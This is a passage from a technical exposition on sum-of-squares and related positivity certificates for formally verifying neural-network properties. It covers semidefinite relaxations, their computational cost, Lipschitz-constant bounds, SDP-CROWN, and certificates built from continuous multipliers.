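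A second line, a1 = 0, a2 = x − 1/2, crosses the first at x = 0, and p = x on it. Sums of squares that vanish at the crossing have a double zero there, so they contribute only terms of order x² nearby. The constraints a1 and u are 0 on the entire second line, which leaves only σ·(a1 − x). This term equals −σx with σ ≥ 0, so it cannot produce the +x in p. The product 2·a2·(a1 − x) can, because it equals x − 2x² on the second line.

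Putinar's theorem still provides a certificate for y ≤ 1/2 + ε for every ε > 0. The polynomial (1 − x1²)(1 − x2²) on the square [−1, 1]² is a standard example of the same gap. It is its own Schmüdgen certificate but has no Putinar certificate of any degree. Allowing products of the constraints does not always suffice either. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues give a version of Motzkin's polynomial in three variables that has no exact Schmüdgen certificate on the cube.

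### Why a bounded input box is enough

A description of a set is Archimedean if, for some number N, the polynomial N minus the sum of the squares of all variables has a certificate of Putinar's form. A set with an Archimedean description is bounded, but some descriptions of bounded sets are not Archimedean, because the property depends on which inequalities are chosen to describe the set.

ReLU networks over a box always have it. For an input in [−1, 1],

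1 − x² = (1/2)(1 − x)²(1 + x) + (1/2)(1 + x)²(1 − x),

which is a Putinar certificate built from 1 + x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0. The bound passes through a ReLU by means of

z² − a² = (a − z)² − 2a(a − z),

where the last term is a multiple of the ReLU's equation, so a² ≤ z². In the two-neuron network this gives a1² ≤ x² ≤ 1. It also gives a2² ≤ (x − 1/2)² ≤ 9/4, because 9/4 − (x − 1/2)² = (1 − x²) + (1 + x). Adding the three bounds gives N = 17/4.

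In a deeper network, each pre-activation has the form z = Σ wi·ai + b, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds z² by (Σ wi² + b²)(Σ ai² + 1). The difference between the two sides is a sum of squares, so we can repeat the argument layer by layer. Both theorems therefore apply to ReLU networks of any depth with a bounded input box.

The inequalities used to describe a set can also affect the degree of its certificates. For example, 1 − x² ≥ 0 and (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0 describe the same interval. With the first, 1 − x² + ε needs no further certificate, because it is the constraint polynomial plus a positive constant. Gilbert Stengle showed in 1996 that, with the second, certifying the same polynomial takes a degree that grows at least like 1/√ε as ε shrinks.

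### Finding a certificate of fixed degree

The search for a sum-of-squares certificate is a search for a Gram matrix. A polynomial f is a sum of squares exactly when f = vᵀQv for a vector v of monomials and a symmetric matrix Q, the Gram matrix, with no negative eigenvalue. Factoring Q as LᵀL expresses f as the sum of the squares of the entries of Lv.

Usually many matrices Q represent the same f, and only some of them qualify. Take x⁴ − x² + 1 with v = (1, x, x²). The monomial x² arises both as x·x and as 1·x², so we can shift weight between the two. The matrices that represent f have the rows

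(1, 0, −c),  (0, 2c − 1, 0),  (−c, 0, 1).

With the obvious choice c = 0, the matrix has the eigenvalue −1, so it does not give a certificate. Every c from 1/2 to 1 works, and c = 1/2 gives the sum of squares at the start of this section. Finding a suitable c means solving a very small semidefinite program.

Finding a certificate for a network works the same way. We fix a degree, then give each sum-of-squares multiplier an unknown Gram matrix and each equation an unknown polynomial multiplier. Expanding the identity and comparing coefficients gives linear equations in the unknowns. The solver minimizes B subject to these linear equations and to the condition that no Gram matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

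For the two-neuron network at degree 2, v = (1, x, a1, a2) and Q has ten distinct entries. There are also six multipliers for the inequalities, 15 for products of two of them, two for the equations, and B itself. That makes 34 unknowns and ten equations, one per monomial. The identity for y ≤ 1/2 is an optimal solution. Its Gram matrix, which encodes 2p², has the rows

(1/2, 0, −1, 1),  (0, 0, 0, 0),  (−1, 0, 2, −2),  (1, 0, −2, 2).

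Both products get the multiplier 2, both equations get −2, and all other multipliers are 0.

A floating-point solver would return these numbers with small errors. Azuma and colleagues solved an example with three unstable neurons, two of which needed a joint certificate of degree 4. The coefficients on the two sides of that certificate differed by up to 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, so it is not yet an exact identity, and turning it into one takes a separate rounding step.

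Linear programs can replace semidefinite ones if the multipliers are nonnegative numbers instead of sums of squares, applied to products of any number of constraints. David Handelman proved that every polynomial that is positive on a bounded polytope has a certificate of this form. An earlier result by Krivine covers general bounded sets, and also uses the factors 1 − gi after scaling each gi to lie between 0 and 1. *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* (Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga, 2026) treats an extended version of Handelman's theorem alongside Putinar's. Certificates with only nonnegative numbers as multipliers are easy to check, because we only need to check signs and compare coefficients. The identity for y ≤ 1/2 is not such a certificate, because 2p² is not a product of constraints.

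### Raising the degree

If the bound at one degree is too weak, we can raise the degree and solve again. Certificates at level k can have terms of degree up to 2k. Each level includes all certificates from the levels below, so the bounds never get worse as k increases. By Schmüdgen's or Putinar's theorem, they converge to the true maximum. Jean Lasserre and Pablo Parrilo introduced this hierarchy around 2000.

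How fast the bounds converge was an open question for more than 20 years. In May 2026, Gribling, de Klerk and Vera proved in *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* that, for polynomials on the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, the error of Putinar's form shrinks at least as fast as (log k)³/k². They expected the true rate to be 1/k². In October, Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues showed that the worst-case rate on the cube is 1/k⁴. They made extensive use of AI and supplied machine-checked proofs in Lean. The worst-case rate is (log k)⁴/k² for general Archimedean descriptions with Putinar's form, and (log k)²/k² for general bounded sets with Schmüdgen's.

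They also extend the faster rate to Archimedean descriptions in which, at every point, the gradients of the constraints that equal 0 there are linearly independent. The ReLU encoding fails this condition at every point because either a or a − z is always 0, which makes the gradient of a(a − z) a multiple of that constraint's gradient. So only the general rates are available for networks. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guaranteed error in the bound under these rates shrinks by a factor of 100 when the degree increases by a factor of 10, with constants that depend on the network.

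Zhao and Gan bound the degree required in Putinar's form in terms of the margin δ, the smallest value of f on the set. For a fixed set and functions of bounded degree and size, the required degree is at most a constant times log²(2/δ)/√δ. The claim y ≤ 0.51 has a margin of 0.01. Tightening it to y ≤ 0.5025 divides the margin by four and roughly triples this bound, because 1/√δ doubles and the logarithmic factor also grows.

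These are worst-case figures, and much lower degrees are sometimes enough. The two-neuron network needs only level 1 once we allow products. Azuma and colleagues prove that level 2 of Putinar's form is exact for certain networks with one hidden layer. The theorem requires that each unstable neuron share inputs with at most one other. If two neurons share inputs, the shared inputs must influence both through a single combined quantity, and each neuron's private inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. The theorem also has a condition on the output being bounded. It does not apply to the two-neuron network, because neither neuron has private inputs. This is consistent with that network having no exact Putinar certificate.

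The low levels matter because the matrices grow quickly. With n variables, the Gram matrix for σ0 at level k has one row for each monomial of degree k or less. For the two-neuron network, the matrix has 4 rows at level 1, 10 at level 2 and 20 at level 3. For an ACAS Xu network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, it would have 306 rows at level 1 and 46,971 at level 2.

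## Computing positivity certificates for real networks, and what they cost

The identity for the two-neuron network fits on one line. In a larger network every neuron adds a variable, and the certificate grows much faster than the network does. Most of the cost comes from the Gram matrix, which for n variables at level k has

(n + k)! / (n!·k!)

rows. The solver must also satisfy one linear equation for each monomial of degree 2k or less. The table counts one variable per neuron and ignores the inputs.

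| Neurons | Level | Rows of the Gram matrix | Distinct entries | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 5,151 | 5,151 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 13 million | 4.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 501,501 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 501,501 | 126 billion | 42 billion |

At 8 bytes per entry, the last Gram matrix alone would fill about a terabyte.

Running time is a tighter limit than memory. Interior-point methods, the standard way to solve semidefinite programs, factor large matrices at every step. Keren, Osadchy and Poranne (2024), in *A practical, fast method for solving sum-of-squares problems for very large polynomials*, timed one on degree-4 polynomials constructed to be sums of squares. It took 2.7 seconds with 10 variables, 255 seconds with 20 and 9,266 seconds with 30. Setting up the 30-variable problem took another 376,000 seconds. They estimated that solving time grows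 as about n^9.5, where n is the number of variables. At that rate, solving a 100-variable problem would take about 27 years.

Their own method starts from a sum of squares with unknown coefficients and adjusts these by gradient descent until the sum matches the target polynomial. It handled 100 variables in about 42 hours on a laptop. The remaining mismatch was about 10⁻⁸ times the size of the coefficient vector, so the result still needs rounding. A verifier's task is harder than this test because it must also find the multipliers and the best bound. Most semidefinite verifiers therefore stay at level 1 or break the problem into smaller pieces.

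### Getting more out of level 1

Level 1, which Raghunathan and colleagues used in 2018, keeps the Gram matrix small, but its bound for the two-neuron network was only 3/4. Adding more quadratic constraints that the network always satisfies can improve the bound with little extra computation.

Some of these help much more than others. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) includes the constraint (a − l)(u − a) ≥ 0 for every neuron whose output a lies between l and u. In the two-neuron network, this adds a1(1 − a1) ≥ 0 and a2(1/2 − a2) ≥ 0, but the bound stays at 3/4. The averaging argument that ruled out a lower bound used only points where a1 is 0 or 1 and a2 = 0, and both new constraints hold at those points.

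Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas proposed a more useful constraint in 2019. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so for any two neurons with pre-activations z_i and z_j,

(a_i − a_j)·((z_i − z_j) − (a_i − a_j)) ≥ 0.

For the two-neuron network z1 − z2 = 1/2 and a1 − a2 = y, so this becomes y(1/2 − y) ≥ 0. With p = 1/2 − y, a level-1 certificate follows at once:

p = 2p² + 2·y(1/2 − y).

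This is a shorter form of the identity from the previous section, where the two products and the two equations add up to 2·y(1/2 − y).

The same holds for any pair of ReLU neurons. If we write b = a − z for the amount by which a neuron's output a exceeds its pre-activation z, the slope constraint equals a_i·b_j + a_j·b_i minus two terms that are 0 on the network. Both a and b are nonnegative, so we could also give each product its own multiplier. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies the relaxation that does this for all products of two such quantities. It is called *doubly nonnegative* because the matrix of products must have no negative eigenvalue and no negative entry. Brown and colleagues derived it in 2022 from an exact but intractable reformulation of the verification problem. When they dropped the sign conditions on the entries, the relative error of the bound rose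 to between 10² and 10⁴. The drawback of the relaxation is its number of constraints, since a thousand neurons have 2,000 quantities a and b, and so about two million products.

### Binary networks

Adding products of constraints also tightens the bounds for binary networks. The weights in these networks are −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron outputs a = 1 or a = −1 according to the sign of its pre-activation z. The constraints a² = 1 and a·z ≥ 0 encode the neuron's output. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every binary network with two or more hidden layers, a linear program bounds some linear function more tightly than the level-1 semidefinite relaxation built from these constraints. The semidefinite bound becomes at least as tight as the linear one after adding redundant products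 such as (a + 1)(m − s) ≥ 0. Here s is the weighted sum that feeds the neuron, and m is the largest value s can take.

They tested the method on two classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, using 100 images. They compared it with Gurobi, a mixed-integer programming solver that branches on the signs of neurons and settles every query if given enough time. They gave Gurobi 600 seconds per image. The table shows the results for one of the two networks. In the first four rows, the attack size is the most that each pixel may change, in grey levels out of 255. In the other rows, it is the maximum Euclidean length of the whole change.

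| Attack | Proved robust, semidefinite | Mean time | Proved robust / proved not robust, mixed-integer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel, 0.25 | 91 | 3.6 s | 95 / 3 | 0.04 s |
| Each pixel, 0.5 | 60 | 6.7 s | 94 / 4 | 1.2 s |
| Each pixel, 1 | 21 | 10.8 s | 50 / 15 | 252 s |
| Each pixel, 1.5 | 6 | 38 s | 12 / 20 | 428 s |
| Euclidean, 10 | 70 | 5.2 s | 93 / 3 | 33 s |
| Euclidean, 20 | 36 | 20 s | 30 / 4 | 447 s |
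| Euclidean, 30 | 13 | 34 s | 6 / 4 | 556 s |

Yang and colleagues report that the semidefinite method had average speedups over the mixed-integer solver of 4.5 times for per-pixel attacks and 11.4 times for Euclidean ones, but the results varied widely. On the weakest attack, the mixed-integer solver was about 90 times faster and settled more images. When the attack could change each pixel by one grey level, the semidefinite method was 23 times faster but proved only 21 images robust, compared with 50 for the mixed-integer solver. The semidefinite method was ahead in both speed and number of images settled only on the stronger Euclidean attacks.

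### Splitting the Gram matrix along the layers

A neuron's constraints involve only that neuron and the layer before it. Newton and Papachristodoulou use this to replace one large Gram matrix with many small ones. We can draw a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that occur in the same constraint. In a layered network, the largest groups in which every point connects to every other (the maximal cliques) are pairs of neighbouring layers.

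The graph is also *chordal*, which means that every cycle of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not neighbors on the cycle. Suppose a symmetric matrix has a zero entry for every two points that the graph does not join. By a theorem about chordal graphs, the matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices with no negative eigenvalue, each of which is zero outside one clique. The solver can therefore look for one small matrix per pair of layers.

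How much this shrinks the problem depends on the network's shape. With 1,000 neurons in 100 layers of 10, each pair of adjacent layers has 20 variables, so level 2 needs 99 blocks with 231 rows each instead of one matrix with 501,501 rows. If the same neurons form 10 layers of 100, each block has 20,301 rows, which is still far too many. The split therefore makes deep networks manageable, but not wide ones. Yang and colleagues note that the split doesn't reduce accuracy at level 1. At higher levels it can weaken the bound, because it leaves out products of variables from distant layers. It also rules out slope constraints between distant layers, so Newton and Papachristodoulou do not use slope constraints at all.

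They compared their method with a dense version and with DeepSDP, the verifier of Fazlyab and colleagues, on networks with random weights, and enlarged the networks until a solve took more than 1,000 seconds. With 100 ReLU layers, the dense version passed that limit once layers had more than two neurons. The sparse version with the lowest-degree multipliers handled wider layers than DeepSDP. On a smaller ReLU network, with eight layers of eight neurons, it was as accurate as DeepSDP, while quadratic multipliers brought the bounds close to the true output range. With eight neurons per layer, however, the quadratic version scaled poorly as they added layers.

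The same framework covers sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions, but only approximately. For the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0, the simplest constraint is

(a − 1/2)(z/4 + 1/2 − a) ≥ 0.

This confines the curve to the region between a horizontal line and the curve's tangent at z = 0. Newton and Papachristodoulou tighten the region by using two such constraints per neuron. The region still contains points off the curve, so raising the degree brings the bound down to the maximum over the region, which may be higher than the network's own maximum. In their largest accuracy test, the bounds were tight for a network with ten sigmoid layers of 50 neurons each. But that network was easier to bound than its size suggests, because its output was nearly constant over the whole input region.

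### Whether a solver can stop early

Solvers often have to stop before they reach the optimum of a large semidefinite program. Whether the result is still a valid bound depends on which problem the solver works on, the primal or the dual.

Suppose it works on the certificate. At level 1, a quadratic polynomial has only one Gram matrix. Once we fix B and the multipliers, the identity therefore determines Q, and all that remains is to check its eigenvalues. If the smallest one is −η, then vᵀQv can fall below 0, but not below −η·vᵀv. In the two-neuron network v = (1, x, a1, a2), and the bounds from the previous section give vᵀv ≤ 21/4. We lose at most 21η/4 and still have a proof that

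y ≤ B + 21η/4.

Any multipliers with the correct signs thus give a valid bound, just as in a linear program. This suits first-order methods, which improve the multipliers by gradient steps and never factor a large matrix. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues introduced such a method for network verification in 2020, making semidefinite verification possible for much larger models. However, in *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) judge that semidefinite relaxations still require too much computation above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

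Low-rank factorization works on the primal problem. For a single input, the pairwise products of the entries of v form the matrix vvᵀ. The relaxation allows any matrix Z that satisfies the same linear conditions and has no negative eigenvalue, and its bound is the largest value of y over all such Z. Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro proposed writing Z as YYᵀ, where Y has a few columns. If Y has 1,001 rows and two columns, the solver handles 2,002 numbers instead of 501,501.

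The low-rank shortcut makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver may get stuck at a local maximum. The value of y there can be smaller than the true bound of the relaxation, and even smaller than an output the network produces. If the solver stops there or stops early, the value it returns may therefore not be a bound.

In 2023, Chiu and Zhang had already combined low-rank factorization with a check for global optimality in the plain level-1 relaxation. For that relaxation, under a mild condition, only one set of multipliers is consistent with the solution, and the solver can find it by solving a linear system. If the matrix S produced by these multipliers has no negative eigenvalue, the solution is a global optimum and S is the Gram matrix of a positivity certificate.

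This check is unreliable for the doubly nonnegative relaxation. Many of the relaxation's sign conditions hold with equality at the solution, so many sets of multipliers are possible, and the solver may return one that fails when another would pass. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues therefore search all the possible sets for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of S. They call the two-column version of the method (DNN)².

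The experiments used random networks with two inputs and either one hidden layer or several hidden layers of four neurons, with 100 networks per shape. The doubly nonnegative relaxation matched the exact optimum to within 10⁻⁴ in all but two instances, while the plain relaxation became looser as the networks grew. The low-rank solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the shape. The check never accepted a wrong answer, but it ran out of time on a correct one in 0.075% of queries.

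This is good evidence that the relaxation is tight, at least on tiny untrained networks that a mixed-integer solver can already handle exactly. The evidence on speed is weaker. The published timings compare only the search for a solution, on networks with every weight equal to 1 and a single allowed input. On these networks, the direct method ran out of memory at 11 layers of 11 neurons, and the low-rank method did not. But the low-rank method's answer is not a certified bound until it passes the check, which is a semidefinite program as large as the one that the factorization avoids. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues leave a faster check to future work.

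### Lipschitz constants

The methods so far need a new computation for each input region, but a single Lipschitz constant can serve many regions. A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number L such that the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If L is a Lipschitz constant of a classifier's margin, and the margin at some image exceeds L·ε, then no change of size up to ε can alter that image's classification.

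A cheap way to get such a number is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. For the two-neuron network, measuring distance by the largest change in any coordinate, this gives 1 × 2 = 2. We can do better by bounding the derivative of the whole network. Let s1 and s2 be the slopes of the two ReLUs, each between 0 and 1. The derivative of y is s1 − s2, and

1 − (s1 − s2) = (1 − s1) + s2,  1 + (s1 − s2) = s1 + (1 − s2).

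Every term on the right is nonnegative, so L = 1, which is the true value. These certificates have Krivine's form, with nonnegative numbers as multipliers. The constant L gives a weak bound on the output itself. Since y = 0 at x = 0, it proves only that y ≤ 1 on [−1, 1].

*Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) does this for deeper networks with smooth activation functions, using a method called LiPopt. The derivative of such a network is a polynomial in the slopes, and its degree grows with the depth. LiPopt uses a linear program to find the best certificate. The number of products grows quickly with their maximum degree. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has about 1.5 million products of degree up to 2, and 930 million of degree up to 3. LiPopt therefore uses only products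 of slopes that lie on connected paths through the network, which helps most when many weights are zero.

One test used a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and 95% of its weights set to zero. Sampling showed that the Lipschitz constant for one output was at least 84.2. LiPopt proved upper bounds of 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4. A semidefinite relaxation proved an upper bound of 98.8, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave 691.5.

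*Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2020) encodes the ReLU's slope s exactly, using the conditions s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − 1/2)z ≥ 0. These force s to be 1 when the ReLU's input z is positive and 0 when it is negative. A full level-2 relaxation would be too large because every hidden neuron depends on every input, so the method uses level 2 only for small groups of variables and level 1 for the constraints that tie the groups together. On a densely connected random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, this gave a bound of 2.68 in 10 seconds. LiPopt gave 4.68 in 71 seconds at degree 3 and ran out of memory at degree 4. When each neuron had only about 20 connections, LiPopt at degree 4 gave a slightly tighter bound (1.43 against 1.45) but took 128 seconds instead of 3.

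The largest network Chen and colleagues tested was a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, which Raghunathan and colleagues had trained with certification in mind. The mixed relaxation gave an upper bound of 14.56 on the constant for one output in 3.4 hours, and level 1 alone gave 17.85 in 48 minutes. Sampling gave a lower bound of 9.69. Chen and colleagues then computed constants that hold over a region containing all the test images, so they could check 10,000 images without solving anything further. They certified 98.8% of the images against changes of 0.01 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 67.6% against changes of 0.1.

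### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

These 2020 networks had hundreds of neurons. SDP-CROWN scales to about 65,000 neurons by solving a small semidefinite problem once, by hand, and using the resulting formula inside α-CROWN. SDP-CROWN applies to inputs within a Euclidean distance ρ of a given point. Ordinary bound propagation gives loose bounds on this ball because its ReLU bounds must hold on the whole box around the ball, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

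Two neurons again show the effect. Take s = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) on the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. The upper edges of the two triangles give

s ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1,

and the right-hand side reaches 1 + √2/2, or about 1.71, on the disc. But ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the constant 1 only has to be an upper bound on (|x1| + |x2|)/2. For every λ > 0,

λx² − |x| + 1/(4λ) = (√λ·|x| − 1/(2√λ))² ≥ 0.

If we add this up for x1 and x2, halve it and use x1² + x2² ≤ 1, we get

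(|x1| + |x2|)/2 ≤ (λ + 1/(2λ))/2.

With λ = 1, the constant drops from 1 to 3/4. The best choice, λ = 1/√2, lowers it to √2/2, so s ≤ √2, which is the true maximum.

The theorem of Chiu and colleagues gives such a constant for a whole layer and for a ball with any centre. It adds one parameter λ per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation needs about n² numbers for a layer of n neurons. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust λ by gradient steps along with the slopes α and stop at any time. Checking the result takes only one more number per layer than for α-CROWN.

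The table shows how many of 200 test images each method could prove robust. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The second column is an upper limit on the robust share, because it excludes only images that the network misclassified or on which an attack succeeded. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier of Wang and colleagues, uses ordinary bound propagation. The last column gives the results of a low-rank solver for the full semidefinite relaxation.

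| Network | Robust at most | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of layer constants | Full semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (MNIST) | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% (0.02 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
| ConvSmall (MNIST) | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% (0.1 s) | too slow |
| CNN-B (CIFAR-10) | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% (0.3 s) | too slow |
| ConvLarge (CIFAR-10) | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | too slow |

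ConvLarge, the network with 65,000 neurons, has 2.47 million parameters. The comparison favours methods that do well when Lipschitz constants are small, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small one. This is why even the crude product of layer constants beats β-CROWN on the three larger networks. SDP-CROWN beats that product on all of them, so the retraining does not account for its whole advantage. The gain also depends on the input region being a Euclidean ball. When each input coordinate varies independently, as in the per-pixel attacks of most verification benchmarks, the true input region is a box, so there is no looseness at the input for SDP-CROWN to remove. On the smallest network, the full semidefinite relaxation proved 53% of the images robust out of a possible 54%, while SDP-CROWN proved 32.5%. SDP-CROWN's formula recovers only part of the full relaxation's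 tightness, but unlike the full relaxation it scales to large networks.

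## Positivity certificates for functions that are not polynomials

Most of the certificates so far rely on the fact that a few polynomial conditions describe a ReLU exactly. Many networks use smooth activation functions instead, such as

- the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z));
- softplus, log(1 + e^z);
- GELU, z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

No finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities describes the graph of any of these functions, so the theorems of Schmüdgen and Putinar do not apply to them directly. Some non-polynomial functions, such as square roots and absolute values, do have such a description. *Positivity and optimization for semi-algebraic functions* (Lasserre and Putinar, 2009) handles these by adding variables, much as the ReLU encoding does, but this does not work for e^z.

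The alternative is to allow more functions in the certificate. If the multipliers can be any continuous functions, every true claim about a continuous function has a certificate. Acquistapace, Andradas and Broglia (2002) proved theorems of this kind for a broad class of functions, and Andreas Fischer gave an explicit construction in 2011. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues reduced Fischer's construction to a short list of axioms.

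### Two theorems with continuous multipliers

Let g be the function that should be nonnegative, such as 1/2 − y, and let f1 ≥ 0, …, fk ≥ 0 describe the region. The construction uses five auxiliary functions. σ, which stood for sums of squares in the classical theorems, now denotes one of these functions. The table gives two choices for each function.

| Function | Role | Square-root version | ReLU version |
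|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | Produces nonnegative values | x² | ReLU(x) |
| ρ(x) | Reverses σ: σ(ρ(x)) = x for x ≥ 0 | √\|x\| | ReLU(x) |
| ξ(x) | A gate: positive when x > 0, otherwise 0 | ReLU(x)² | ReLU(x)² |
| δ(x) | Always positive and at least 2x | 2√(1 + x²) | 2·ReLU(x) + 1 |
| ν(x, y) | Positive if x or y is; at most y when x ≤ 0 < y | √(x² + y²) + x | max(x, y) |

In addition, σ(xy) must equal σ(x)σ(y) for nonnegative x and y. The auxiliary functions need not match the network's activation functions, so either version works for a GELU network.

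The strict theorem assumes that g > 0 everywhere in the region. It then provides functions t0, …, tk, positive everywhere, with

g = σ(t0) + σ(t1)·f1 + … + σ(tk)·fk.

This looks like Putinar's form, but the region need not be bounded or have an Archimedean description.

The weak theorem assumes only that g ≥ 0 in the region, as with the claim y ≤ 1/2. It provides nonnegative functions p, t0, …, tk with

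σ(p)·g = σ(t0) + σ(t1)·f1 + … + σ(tk)·fk,

where p is 0 exactly where g is 0. Without this condition on the zeros, we could set p and every ti to 0 and "prove" anything. With it, a negative value of g somewhere in the region would make the left-hand side negative there, while the right-hand side cannot be.

In both theorems, the formulas for the multipliers depend only on k, and we can substitute any functions for g and the constraints. But the classical theorems are not special cases, because the multipliers use gates. A gate is 0 on the negative half-line and positive on the positive half-line, so it cannot be a polynomial.

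### How the construction works

The strict construction has four steps.

1. **Combine the constraints into one function.** Let h be the sum of (ξ(−fi) + εi)·fi over all the constraints. The gate ξ(−fi) opens only where fi is negative, so a violated constraint pulls h down. The correction εi keeps each weight positive. The functions δ and ν make εi small enough that h stays negative wherever g ≤ 0. So h ≥ 0 throughout the region, and g > 0 wherever h ≥ 0.

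2. **Find a multiplier for each part of the plane.** We now want a w > 0 with g − w·h > 0. The pair (g, h) never lies in the quadrant where g ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0. Three overlapping parts cover the rest of the plane, and each has a simple multiplier:

| Part of the (g, h)-plane | w | g − w·h |
|---|---|---|
| g + 4h > 0 | g/(g + h) | g²/(g + h) |
| g + h < 0 | (g + h)/h | −h |
| g > 0 > h | 1 | g − h |

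3. **Glue the multipliers together.** As x varies, (g, h) moves from one part to another, and switching abruptly between multipliers would make w discontinuous. So w is a weighted average of the three, with weights ξ(g + 4h), ξ(−(g + h)) and ξ(−gh), each positive only in its own part. Since g − w·h is linear in w, it stays positive under averaging.

4. **Read off the certificate.** Let u = g − w·h. Then g = u + w·h, which is u plus the sum of w·(ξ(−fi) + εi)·fi. Applying ρ to u gives t0, and applying it to the factors in front of the fi gives the other ti.

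The weak construction leaves out the corrections εi, so h is 0 in the region and negative outside it. The three parts then do not cover the points where g = h = 0. To avoid dividing by 0 there, the construction first multiplies g by a function that has the same zeros as g.

### A rounding example

Kim and colleagues work out a weak certificate for a function that is not even continuous. Let Q(x) be x rounded to the nearest integer, with halves rounded up. The claim is that Q(x) ≥ 1 whenever x ≥ 1, so g = Q − 1 and the only constraint is f = x − 1 ≥ 0. All numbers are rational. With the ReLU version of the auxiliary functions, σ leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged, so the certificate has the form

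p·(Q − 1) = t0 + t1·(x − 1).

For x < 1/2, write A = 1 − Q, B = 1 − x and C = A + B³, all of which are positive. The formulas then give:

| Range of x | p | t0 | t1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1/2 | A²⁸·B⁴²·C¹⁶ | B³·p | A²⁸·B⁴¹·C¹⁷ |
| 1/2 ≤ x < 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 3/2 | (Q − 1)⁷² | (Q − 1)⁷³ | 0 |

At x = 0, for example, Q = 0, A = B = 1 and C = 2, so p = t0 = 65,536, t1 = 131,072, and both sides equal −65,536. For x < 1/2, dividing both sides by p reduces the identity to −A = B³ − C, which is the definition of C. For 1/2 ≤ x < 3/2 both sides are 0, and for x ≥ 3/2 they are visibly equal. The function p is 0 exactly where Q = 1, as the theorem requires.

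The exponents come from using one formula for every problem, and they make p about 10³⁷ already at x = −1. A certificate made for this problem alone can be much simpler. One such certificate has p = 1 everywhere, with t0 = 0 and t1 = (1 − Q)/(1 − x) for x < 1/2, and t0 = Q − 1 and t1 = 0 for x ≥ 1/2. Since p is never 0, a negative g would still give a contradiction, so the proof is sound.

### How long the formulas are

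Kim and colleagues count the symbols in the formulas when every repeated part is written out in full. The right-hand side of the strict certificate has

72k³ + 232k² + 224k + 51

symbols, which is 579 for k = 1. For the weak certificate the left-hand side has 532k + 467 symbols and the right-hand side has 707k² + 1370k + 649. They do not claim that these lengths are minimal.

The number k counts constraints, not neurons or inputs. If we treat the whole network as one function of its input, g already contains the network, and only the input region contributes constraints. A box has two constraints per input, so k = 10 for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs.

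If we instead make every neuron's output a variable, each ReLU neuron adds three constraints: a ≥ 0, a − z ≥ 0 and −a(a − z) ≥ 0. The first two imply a(a − z) ≥ 0. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network then bring k to 910. A sigmoid neuron would add two constraints, because its equation counts as two inequalities.

| Query | k | Strict certificate | Weak certificate, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
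| Two-neuron network as one function | 2 | 2,003 | 7,748 |
| Two-neuron network, neuron by neuron | 8 | 53,555 | 61,580 |
| ACAS Xu network as one function | 10 | 97,491 | 90,836 |
| ACAS Xu network, neuron by neuron | 910 | 54 billion | 587 million |

These counts treat g and each fi as a single symbol, however large the network inside g is. For any query about continuous functions, we can reduce k to 1 by replacing f1, …, fk with their minimum, which is continuous and is nonnegative exactly when all the fi are. The length therefore depends more on how we write the query than on how hard it is.

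Most of the symbols are also repetitions. A program that computes each shared part once needs a number of steps proportional to k. If computing g and the constraints takes S steps, computing the multipliers as well brings the total to S plus a multiple of k. For a large network treated as one function, evaluating the certificate at a given input therefore takes little more computation than running the network.

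### Checking the identity

These certificates are short and always available, but they do not yet give an outsider a reason to believe the claim. The case with no constraints shows why. The strict certificate then simplifies to g = σ(ρ(g)). In the square-root version, this is

g = (√|g|)² = |g|.

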